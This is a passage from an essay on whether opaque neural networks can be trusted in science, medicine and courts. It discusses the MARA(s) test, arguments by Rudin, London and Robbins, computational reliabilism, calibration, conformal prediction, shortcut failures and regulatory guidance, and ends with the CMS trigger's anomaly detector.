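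A court or a hospital can't treat its failures so lightly. The alternative is model-reasoning, in which people examine the model before they use it. For example, they can check that a regression predicts a higher weight for taller people. A black box doesn't allow this, so Rodu and Baiocchi ask whether the problem is one for which outcome-reasoning is enough. They propose four conditions, abbreviated to MARA:

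- **Measurement:** people can compare the predictions with what actually happens after the algorithm goes into use.
- **Adaptability:** developers can correct the algorithm quickly enough for the correction to help.
- **Resilience:** the people concerned can tolerate the errors that build up.
- **Agnosis:** they can accept an algorithm that may conflict with their beliefs, whether about facts or about morality.

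If a problem fails even one condition, its users need model-reasoning. The test's full name, MARA(s), includes s for the stakeholders because people can judge the same problem differently. A trading firm with large reserves may tolerate losses while its algorithm improves, but a family with modest savings may not.

The test gives very different results for micrographs and for predictions of reoffending:

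| Condition | Segmenting micrographs in a laboratory | Predicting reoffending for a court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | Partly met, since researchers can outline a sample by hand | Not met for prisoners, since nobody can observe what they would have done if free |
| Adaptability | Met, since researchers can retrain the network before they publish | Doubtful, since a recession or pandemic may change behaviour before developers can respond |
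| Resilience | Usually met, since most errors cost time or money | Not met for defendants, who may lose their liberty |
| Agnosis | Usually met, since few people mind how a program finds an edge | Not met, since a defendant may deserve a reason and some reasons are immoral |

In Rodu and Baiocchi's court example, a county holds a contest for a prediction program. Company A wins with an extremely complex algorithm, company B comes second with a secret one, and company C comes third with a linear regression that it is willing to publish. The county chooses A. Public defenders might be unable to criticise the mathematics, but they could still object that the contest tested the programs only on existing data, and that the problem does not meet the conditions for relying on such a test.

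They don't discuss micrographs, but one of their examples is similar. The Pew Research Center wanted to know which of 44,792 Facebook posts by members of the US Congress were about sexual assault. Its researchers labelled about 500 by hand, trained a classifier on them, used it on the rest and checked a few of the results. Strictly speaking, this fails the measurement condition, because the purpose of the classifier was to avoid reading all the posts.

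Rodu and Baiocchi nevertheless find Pew's method acceptable. They consider whether this is because readable methods would have worked less well, because the findings were unsurprising, or because mistakes would have done little harm, and they conclude that only the low risk of harm can justify the method. If the study had decided where millions of dollars went, the other two reasons would not have been enough. They suggest checking more of the labels as the consequences become more serious, up to checking every one. A student comparing two alloys in micrographs might therefore check a few dozen outlines, while a factory that uses micrographs to decide whether turbine blades are safe would need to check far more.

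MARA(s) is more useful for finding problems than for solving them. For a task with no known algorithm, there may be no readable model for stakeholders to examine. Rodu and Baiocchi say they know of no effective algorithm that allows model-reasoning when a prediction replaces a measurement, and that labelling by hand remains a serious alternative when much is at stake. Switching to a readable model doesn't meet the measurement condition either. A court using the three-rule CORELS model still couldn't observe what imprisoned people would have done if released, though defendants could at least argue about the rules.

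### Networks that only suggest ideas

Holm's third case avoids most of these difficulties because nobody has to believe what the network predicts. Duede develops this point using a distinction the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in 1938. The *context of discovery* is how scientists arrive at an idea, and the *context of justification* is how they show it is true. Duede argues that opacity does no harm if scientists use a network only for discovery.

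His main example is from knot theory. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with geometric quantities and with algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. They had imagined that the two kinds were connected but didn't know how. In 2021 Alex Davies, Petar Veličković and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric quantities. Its accuracy on held-out knots was about 0.78, compared with 0.25 for guessing, so there was probably a connection.

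The researchers then calculated how strongly the network's error responded to each input. Three inputs were most important: the real and imaginary parts of a quantity called the meridional translation, μ, and the longitudinal translation, λ. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, as the real part of λ/μ, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They constructed knots that broke their first conjecture, revised it, and proved that there is a constant c such that every hyperbolic knot K satisfies

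|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, and the geometric quantities vol and inj are the volume and the injectivity radius. The theorem limits how far twice the signature can be from the slope. Its proof doesn't depend on the network, so the theorem would be just as certain if the network had been less accurate or had been right for strange reasons.

Duede's second example is a 2018 network that predicted where aftershocks would occur after a large earthquake. It had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the best existing theory. The researchers found three physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in its predictions, and Duede argues that the theory they improved using this clue stands on its own evidence. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a logistic regression with two parameters predicted aftershocks about as well as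 the network. This fits Duede's claim that the network wasn't needed to justify the theory, but it also suggests that the researchers could have got the same clue from a model they could interpret.

Preprocessing usually doesn't qualify for Duede's exemption. If a researcher counts the pixels that a network labels as particles and reports that particles make up 12 percent of an alloy, nobody then confirms the figure by other means. The labels take the place of observations, so their errors carry over into the result. A network that searches thousands of micrographs for unusual ones is closer to discovery if a person then measures those by hand. Even so, the exemption covers only findings about the individual micrographs. If the researcher uses them to calculate how common some feature is, the network's selection affects the answer.

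Duede thinks that scientists who treat a network's outputs as findings will usually need to know how the network works, because good test results give only inductive support. That requirement would rule out a lot of preprocessing. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, rejects a similar demand by the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen. He points out that it can be rational to trust scientists' own classifications, even though nobody can inspect everything that goes on in their minds and irrelevant features could influence them unconsciously.

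Peters's comparison is a good argument against requiring a complete account of how each label came about, but it doesn't show that a network deserves as much trust as a trained person. We know a fair amount about the mistakes people make when they look at pictures, but networks make different ones. For example, Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Researchers therefore can't rely on their experience with people and need evidence about when a particular network fails.

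### Rudin's case against black boxes in high-stakes decisions

The sharpest disagreements are about decisions that affect people. Rudin opposes black boxes in high-stakes decisions partly because interpretable models often predict just as well. She also thinks that explaining the black box with a second model, as LIME does, makes things worse. If the explanation matches the black box 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

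Rudin argues that an explanation may misdescribe a black box's method. Her example is a linear model that the news organisation ProPublica built of the COMPAS scores. The model included race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, but only things such as age and criminal history that are correlated with race. She makes a similar criticism of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. In one of her examples, the map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps don't explain why the highlighted parts should indicate a dog.

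Rudin also objects to how people use the scores. A judge has to combine a risk score with facts that the program doesn't use. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. She also points out that the program's many inputs make typing errors more likely. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 73 percent of forms contain at least one error. The company that sells the program profits from it, but defendants bear the harm if a wrong score lengthens their prison sentences.

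These are serious objections to COMPAS, but not all of them apply to neural networks. Publishing COMPAS would be enough to show judges what it leaves out, and a network that reads scans doesn't need anyone to type in 130 answers. But the objection to unfaithful explanations applies to any model that is too complex to read.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes where an interpretable model does equally well, but she accepts that the ban could discourage companies from doing useful work if governments applied it too broadly. She also suggests a weaker rule, which would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems a good idea even if one doubts her other claims, because it would make organisations try the alternatives and would show how much accuracy the black box adds. Neither rule would ban a network that is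 clearly more accurate than every interpretable model, although Rudin says she has never come across a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box.

### London's reply from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that demanding explanations can harm patients. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

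London concludes that when doctors know little about causes, careful testing matters more than explanation. He considers it a dangerous prejudice to prefer a simpler model that misses more disease, unless patients gain something else in return. He would restrict each system to tasks where tests have shown it to be accurate, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials that compare these systems with standard care and measure what happens to patients.

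London and his opponents disagree about a well-known example, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the additional treatment reduced their risk. Caruana's group preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight for asthma. London replies that the network was right about the risk under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use its answer to decide who needs care. He is right, but someone has to notice that these are two different questions before the hospital starts sending asthmatic patients home, and that is easier if the effect of asthma is visible in the model.

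Buijsman also questions London's reliance on accuracy, because patients are affected by the decisions doctors make with a system's help, and these can be worse than the system's own answers. In an experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time alone and 53.9 percent with advice from a system that was right 86 percent of the time, mainly because they usually kept their first answer when the system disagreed. People can also rely on a system too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters with a system that was 85 percent accurate did worse than those with one that was 75 percent accurate, because they put in less effort.

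Explanations have not reliably solved this problem. Buijsman cites several studies in which showing people the most important features did little or nothing to improve their decisions. A few newer studies had better results with explanations that made it easier to check the answer. Reviews and job applications are different from medical scans, so we can't tell from these experiments how much radiologists would gain or lose. The experiments do support London's demand for trials that measure patient outcomes, because testing the system alone would miss the effects Buijsman describes. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better results in practice, there is no argument against it based on outcomes.

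### Which decisions need reasons?

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that the need for an explanation comes from the harm a decision might do, whoever or whatever makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. He therefore thinks people are wrong to ask whether an AI system is explainable.

By this standard, many opaque systems need no explanation. If a network flags a credit-card payment as possible fraud, the bank blocks the card until the customer confirms the payment, and all that matters is how well the network detects fraud. Robbins also defends a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected 93 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. But an operator may pay less attention when the program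 raises no alarm, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did with a good system. Robbins is therefore too optimistic when he says the program can't cause harm because a patient whose case it misses is no worse off than without it.

For decisions that do need an explanation, Robbins is stricter than Rudin and would not allow machine learning at all. His objection to explainable AI is that people can't judge whether an explanation is acceptable unless they already know which considerations should count. If they know that, he says, they can write those considerations into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

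In recognition tasks, people can know what would justify a decision without knowing how to find it in the raw data. A surgeon may know that the size and position of a tumour are good reasons to operate, but nobody can write down how to find the tumour among the pixels of a scan. Such knowledge is more useful for loan applications, where the considerations are already columns in a table. A bank can't work out how much weight to give income just from knowing that it should count, but an interpretable model can learn this from data.

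### Where they disagree

A hospital might have to choose between a network that finds 94 out of 100 cancers and a readable model that finds 90, with equally many false alarms. London would choose the network if trials confirmed the difference, because the readable model would miss four more cancers. Rudin would probably want to improve the readable model and its data first, but her stronger rule would allow the network. Robbins would object to letting the network make the diagnosis, because a diagnosis needs reasons that a doctor can assess.

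If both models found 94, Rudin would require the readable one, and London's argument gives no reason to oppose her, since patients would lose nothing. Robbins would still object to the network. So Rudin and London disagree mostly about facts: how often a readable model is less accurate, and how often reading it reveals errors that tests would miss. Robbins disagrees with London about what people are owed.

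The article *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* is closer to London's view. It argues that the kind of explanation people have reason to want is difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. Buijsman lists the main arguments on the other side: people need reasons in order to contest decisions, plan their lives and hold officials to account, even if the outcomes would be the same without them. These arguments are strong when a court sends someone to prison, but they don't apply to micrographs, because no one whose case is being decided is owed an explanation.

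As a compromise for high-stakes decisions, Buijsman suggests that an opaque system may support the person who decides, as long as that person can explain the decision without referring to the system. Preprocessing can sometimes meet this condition. If a network outlines a tumour, a doctor can compare the outline with the scan and then give the tumour's size as the reason for operating. But if a network reconstructed the scan itself from incomplete measurements, the doctor may have no other picture to compare it with, and the explanation then depends on the network.

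### Opacity in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act doesn't ban opaque models from the uses it classes as high-risk, which include assessing for the police how likely someone is to reoffend. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and to tell those organisations about the systems' accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can disregard or override the output. Under Article 86, people significantly affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act is closer to Robbins's position than to Rudin's, because the explanation is about the decision and no article requires an interpretable model.

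Some preprocessing falls outside these rules. The Act doesn't cover systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it wouldn't apply to a network that segments micrographs only for a research laboratory. Within the listed high-risk uses, it also exempts systems that pose no significant risk and only do preparatory work for an assessment, unless they profile people. A provider might therefore argue that its network only prepares data, even if a later decision depends heavily on those data.

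The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

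## How can a black box be shown to be reliable?

The arguments for using a black box depend on how often it will be right in actual use. Evidence of this has to come from tests, comparisons with other methods and knowledge of the training data, because nobody can work it out by reading the weights of a large network.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Alvin Goldman, who developed the view, illustrated it with an espresso machine. A good cup today is a reason to expect another tomorrow if the machine is reliable, but not if an unreliable machine made it by luck.

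Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this idea to computer simulations under the name *computational reliabilism*. Scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results without following its steps if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the view to medicine. They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, hospital staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even though nobody can say how the system arrived at it.

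Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly computes its mathematical model, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result. For example, one group compared two very differently built simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy.
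- The history of successful and failed uses of similar methods.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Verification is less useful for a neural network than for a simulation, because labelled examples are the network's only specification, so validation matters more. Durán and Formanek add that scientists also need reasons to trust the validation method, and they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. For example, a test of a tumour detector is only as reliable as the labels doctors gave the test scans.

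In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) describes reliability as a tendency to give right answers over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that haven't come up yet. He says that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record". A record is evidence of this tendency, and so is knowledge of how people built and used the system. He compares this with a microscope, which scientists trust partly because its makers used the laws of optics and partly because other trained people can accept or reject what an observer reports.

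Even a justified belief in a system's prediction doesn't determine what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a system that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both could accept the prediction and be trying to keep the baby safe.

### Records and their conditions

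*Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (2020) quotes a British standard that defines reliability as the probability that something will do its job "under stated conditions for a stated period of time". By this definition, it makes sense to call a network reliable only for specified conditions and a specified period. The main objection to computational reliabilism is that people often know the conditions under which a network was tested but not those under which it will later be used.

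Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, illustrate this with a network that rates how serious a patient's cancer is. Some patients live near a toxic factory, and when a scan is unclear, the network correctly treats their postcode as a sign of severe disease. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the network may keep rating their tumours as more serious than they are, and some of these patients may have unnecessary operations. This would be hard to notice, because once a tumour has been removed, doctors can't tell whether it would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials can reveal such overtreatment.

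Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. This disagreement shows that the American record was not enough to justify using the system elsewhere. It doesn't prove that the system was wrong, since the local doctors may have been wrong or had different treatments available.

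So the objection restricts computational reliabilism but doesn't refute it. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) makes the restriction explicit by equating the probability of a true belief with the model's accuracy over "the relevant set of situations". It is hard to tell whether the test cases belong to that set. *Robustness quantification* (2025) describes distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data in use, as very common, and says people often ignore it by tacitly assuming the two are the same.

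### What a run of correct answers proves

If the test cases do resemble the later ones, a simple calculation shows how much a perfect test result is worth. Suppose that a network makes errors at an unknown rate p, and that it answers n independent test cases without a mistake. The probability of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this probability to 5 percent and take logarithms:

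n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If dose-AI gets 3,000 test doses right, its developers can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 0.1 percent. This means that if the true rate were 0.1 percent or higher, 3,000 doses without an error would happen at most about one time in twenty. One error in the 3,000 cases would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 percent.

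The cases have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 cases are 30 scans from each of 100 patients, and the network gets either all or none of a patient's scans right. The test then contains only 100 independent cases, and the bound is 3 percent. Developers can also invalidate the test by reusing it. If they change the network after every failure until it gets all 3,000 cases right, they have chosen it for its answers to those cases, and the formula no longer applies.

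The bound also applies only to the average error rate across all cases. If 1 percent of patients have a pacemaker, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 30 of them. Thirty cases without an error can only rule out error rates above about 10 percent among them. A network that failed on 2 percent of patients with pacemakers, and on nobody else, would make no errors in the test more than half the time.

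An average error rate also isn't enough for a doctor to decide between her own judgement and the network's when they differ about one patient. According to *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), computational reliabilism suggests that she should defer to whichever of them is more reliable, but the theory can't yet resolve such disagreements. The network might be more reliable overall but less reliable for patients like this one. An estimate of how certain the network's answer is for this patient would be more useful.

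### Calibration

Most recognition networks give a score between 0 and 1 with each answer. It is natural to read a score of 0.9 as a 90 percent chance of being right, but nothing in the arithmetic guarantees this. A network is *calibrated* if the reading is correct, so that for every score s,

P(answer is right | score = s) = s

Developers can check whether a network's confidence scores match its accuracy by sorting its answers on held-out examples into groups with similar scores. If 1,000 answers have scores of about 0.9 and only 800 are right, the network is overconfident.

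In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were often overconfident. Temperature scaling largely corrected this. It divides the network's raw outputs by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities. Developers choose T using held-out examples. A value above 1 makes the scores less extreme but doesn't change which answer has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

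Good calibration alone doesn't make a network useful. If 30 percent of scans show a tumour, a network that gives every scan a 30 percent chance of a tumour is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which scans show one.

Calibration also depends on new cases coming from the same distribution as the examples developers used to check or adjust the scores. Suppose a network is calibrated at a hospital where 30 percent of scans show a disease, and it scores a scan 0.8. The odds of disease are then 4 to 1, up from 0.43 to 1 before the scan, so the scan has multiplied the odds by 9.3. At a second hospital, only 3 percent of scans show the disease, so the starting odds are 0.031 to 1. If the disease looks the same there, an identical scan raises the odds to 0.29 to 1, a probability of 22 percent, but the network still scores it 0.8.

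Developers can correct a network's confidence scores for differences in disease rates between hospitals if they know those rates. It is harder to correct for differences in scanners or in patients' other illnesses. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues distorted test pictures by increasing amounts and found that calibration generally got worse along with accuracy. Scores that were trustworthy on ordinary pictures became misleading on distorted ones, where people would most need a warning that the network might be wrong.

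### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, gives a list of possible answers instead of a single one. The list is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, even if the network's scores are badly calibrated.

In the most common version, a hospital sets aside 999 scans with known diagnoses that the network was not trained on. For each scan, it calculates 1 minus the score the network gave to the correct diagnosis, so a large number means the network did badly. It sorts the 999 numbers from smallest to largest and, for 95 percent coverage, takes the 950th. If that number is 0.7, the list for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a score of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

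In general, for n scans and an acceptable error rate α, the hospital uses the number in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. To see why this works, imagine adding the new patient's number for the correct diagnosis to the other 999. If the new scan is just another scan from the same source, its number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. It falls in one of the first 950 with a probability of 95 percent, and then the list includes the correct diagnosis.

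This argument assumes nothing about how the network works. A poor network produces long lists. The argument does assume that the old and new scans are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. A new scanner or a change in the patients breaks this assumption.

The 95 percent is again an average. If nine in ten patients are easy cases and the list includes the right diagnosis for 99 percent of them, the method can reach 95 percent overall while including it for only 59 percent of the difficult cases. A hospital can run the procedure separately for different groups, but it has to know in advance which groups matter and have enough labelled scans from each.

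### Failures that held-out tests missed

The rule of three, calibration and conformal prediction all assume that new data resemble the old. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. Shortcuts are particularly dangerous because they also work on the held-out examples, and so raise the test score, if developers take those examples at random from the same collection.

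An early case was ALVINN, a network that Dean Pomerleau trained to steer a military Humvee. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) describes how, in 1991, Pomerleau would drive for a few minutes while the network learned from his steering, and then let it drive. This went well until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. He tested the network's responses to many different images and found that it had been using the grass at the roadside, which was missing on the bridge, to work out the direction of the road.

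John Zech and colleagues (2018) studied networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays, using about 158,000 X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34 percent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the combined data from these two, predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Networks could identify the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9 percent of the time.

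A network trained on both hospitals' X-rays had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from the third system, in Indiana. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers selected training data in which the two hospitals had equal rates. A network trained on these data did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out data. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on held-out data but significantly worse in Indiana.

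Buijsman's objection to recognising criminals by their faces applies to a real network that Durán discusses. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it in 2016 using about 1,850 identity photographs, and it had an AUC of 0.954. To check for overfitting, they gave the photographs random labels and retrained the network, and its accuracy fell to 48 percent. This is good evidence that the two sets of photographs really differed, but not that the difference had anything to do with crime. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West later suggested that the network had learned to detect smiles. Durán therefore considers a connection with what experts know about the subject to be part of reliability.

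Shortcuts also occur in large, recent networks. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested leading models, including GPT-5, on medical questions with images. The models often answered correctly even without the image that the question supposedly required. Trivial rewording also changed some answers. A high score on such questions therefore doesn't establish that a model can read a scan. Newer models may do better, but their developers would need to run the same kind of test to show it.

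Sometimes researchers can see that a network has failed but can't tell why. Doboszewski and Elder describe a 2022 project in which Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues used about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes. Their network could estimate the density of matter in a universe to within about 10 percent from a single galaxy. But a network trained on one suite of simulations, IllustrisTNG, couldn't do this for galaxies from another suite, SIMBA, and a network trained on SIMBA couldn't do it for galaxies from IllustrisTNG. Doboszewski and Elder note that the networks' opacity makes it hard to tell whether the two suites differ too much or the networks learned quirks of the software. Either way, since the networks fail on galaxies from a suite they weren't trained on, nobody should expect them to work on galaxies in the real universe.

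In most of these cases, researchers found the problem without examining the network's weights. They used data from another source, deliberately changed the input, or removed the information that the network was supposed to need. Such tests are much more informative than a larger random sample of the same data, but they can only reveal problems that someone thought to test for or that happen to appear in the new data.

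### Four conditions for trusting an opaque method

Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for using opaque methods in astrophysics:

1. The training data are large and varied enough to cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. Researchers test the method in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
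4. The results agree with those of independent methods.

They consider the first two necessary in every case. If the third also holds, astronomers can use the method within the explored domain, but they need the fourth to go beyond it.

The Event Horizon Telescope illustrates the difference. Its data take so long to analyse that the image from the 2018 observations only came out in 2024. Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers could use a network to speed up the analysis of repeat observations of the same two black holes at the same resolution, because they can compare its results with existing images. Doboszewski and Elder would not trust a network by itself to reveal finer detail than the telescope can resolve, since there would be nothing to compare it with.

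The first condition is hard to meet because researchers must know what the reasonable possibilities are before they can cover them. The cosmologists had 2,000 simulated universes, but the differences between the two suites mattered more than the number.

The fourth condition depends on the methods being truly independent. Suppose two methods each give a wrong result in 5 percent of cases. Both are wrong in only 0.25 percent of cases if their errors are unrelated, but in 5 percent if they make the same mistakes, and then their agreement adds no evidence. Two networks trained on the same simulations could easily share their mistakes. The same problem affects PRIMO, a method that sharpened a black-hole image using assumptions taken partly from earlier analyses of the same data.

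These conditions are sensible, but they leave open how varied the data must be and how much agreement is enough. They also require another way of getting the answer, which many users of networks don't have. Researchers can use a slow method on a sample, but if no other method exists, they can't meet the fourth condition.

### Asteroids in Hubble's archive

Doboszewski and Elder's main example of a trustworthy black box is a search for asteroids in old pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope. An asteroid that crosses the view during an exposure leaves a trail, often curved. The search, described in *Hubble Asteroid Hunter* (Kruk, García Martín and colleagues, 2022), began with more than 11,000 volunteers, who looked at sections of the images and found nearly 1,500 trails. Ten people checked each section.

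The researchers used these trails to train a network with Google's AutoML, a service that designs networks automatically. Training it on asteroid trails alone produced many false positives, because cosmic rays and galaxies that gravity distorts into arcs can look similar. They therefore also trained it to recognise cosmic rays, satellites and these arcs. In the held-out test, 73.6 percent of the network's asteroid detections were correct, and it found 58.2 percent of the asteroid trails.

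The network then searched 149,292 sections, including newer ones that the volunteers had not seen, and flagged 997 possible trails that the volunteers had not marked. Together, they had found 2,487 candidates. Many of these were the volunteers' work, though Doboszewski and Elder seem to credit the network with all of them. Three of the scientists looked at every candidate. They accepted 1,790, identified 410 as cosmic rays and rejected the other 287 as false or ambiguous. They then removed trails from observations aimed at solar-system objects, and a few that overlapped, which left 1,701.

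The search meets the conditions fairly well. The training data came from the same archive and included the main lookalikes, and the researchers looked for biases and corrected one. People already know what asteroid trails look like in Hubble images. The three scientists provided a separate check. The researchers also compared the trails with the predicted positions of known asteroids, which the network had never used, and this provided an even better check for the 670 trails that matched.

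The final catalogue is trustworthy mainly because scientists checked the network's reports. In the test, more than a quarter of its reports were wrong. Checking was practical because the scientists only had to look at 2,487 candidates instead of about 150,000 sections. The same approach would not work for a network that changes every pixel of every scan, because there would be no short list to check.

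Inspecting the candidates also reveals nothing about the trails that everyone missed. These hardly matter for studying particular asteroids, but they matter a lot for estimating how many there are, and Kruk and colleagues also used their results to estimate the number of asteroids per square degree of sky. Scientists could check for missed trails by inspecting a random sample of the rejected sections. If they looked at 3,000 and found no trails, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to 0.1 percent, or about 150 sections with missed trails in the whole archive.

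### What regulators ask for

Some safety requirements in aviation are too strict to verify by testing alone. For large passenger aircraft, European and American guidance interprets the rules as allowing a catastrophic failure less than about once in a billion flight hours. Establishing this through tests would require three billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take one aircraft more than 300,000 years of continuous flying. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers develop a system and what happens if part of it fails.

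The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies this approach to networks in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist or work together with people. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that their data represent those conditions. They must keep the test data separate from the training data, estimate how well the results carry over to new cases and plan how to monitor the system in use. The agency also wants users to get explanations suited to their work. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on more formal guidance for trustworthy AI.

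The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers of medical devices describe where the training and test data came from, how experts determined the correct answers and how the two sets were kept independent. It also recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for relevant groups of patients, and explain how they will detect a decline in performance after the device goes on sale. The draft doesn't require an interpretable model.

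The FDA also has a procedure for networks that manufacturers intend to update. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can include in its original application a plan that lists the intended changes, the tests each new version must pass and the possible effects on patients. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Any other significant change needs a new application, because the evidence for the old network may not apply to the new one.

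## How do networks preprocess sensor data?

A test can show how often a network makes mistakes, but the damage that a mistake does also depends on the network's job. If a network deletes data, nobody can check its mistakes later. If it outlines the objects in a picture, people can still compare the outlines with the picture. These are four common jobs in preprocessing:

| Job | Input | Output | Example |
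| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting events | Measurements of one event in a particle detector | A score that determines whether to store the event | AXOL1TL |
| Segmenting images | A picture | A label for every pixel | U-Net |
| Removing noise | A noisy picture | An estimate of the clean picture | The denoising network in AIRI |
| Reconstructing an object | Indirect or incomplete measurements | A picture of the object | R2D2 |

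### Selecting events at the Large Hadron Collider

CMS is one of the large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider. Two beams of protons cross inside it 40 million times a second, and physicists call everything that happens in one crossing an event. Creel's figure of 600 million a second counts individual collisions, and one crossing usually produces many. Zipper (2024), in *Real-time Anomaly Detection in the CMS Experiment*, puts the data flow from the detector at more than 60 terabytes a second, far more than CMS can store, so a system called the trigger selects the events to keep.

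*Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (Gandrakota, 2024) describes the trigger's two stages. The Level-1 trigger runs on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular calculation. It has 4 microseconds for each event and passes on about 100,000 events a second. Ordinary processors then analyse those events more fully and store about 1,000 of them a second. Overall, CMS keeps about one event in 40,000. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) points out that nobody can recover an event the trigger has rejected.

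Most of the Level-1 trigger is designed to detect things that physicists already expect. According to the CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026), the trigger contains 141 purpose-built algorithms and keeps an event if any of them accepts it. For example, one rule accepts events in which the jets, narrow sprays of particles, have a large total momentum. An unknown particle might produce events that none of these algorithms accept. Physicists can't write a rule for a signature they haven't imagined, and they have no labelled examples of it either.

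AXOL1TL gets around this by learning what ordinary events look like. Its input is a short summary of an event: the momentum and direction of up to 10 jets, 4 electrons or photons and 4 muons, and the momentum that appears to be missing. This comes to at most 57 numbers. During training, one part of the network, the encoder, compresses them into eight numbers, each with an uncertainty, and another part, the decoder, reconstructs the original summary. The training events are a sample that CMS recorded regardless of what they contained. Training penalises poor reconstructions and also penalises encoder outputs that are far from zero, so common events get outputs near zero. In 2024 the trigger ran only the encoder and used the score

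μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ₈²

where the μ are the eight outputs. If the score is above a threshold, the trigger keeps the event.

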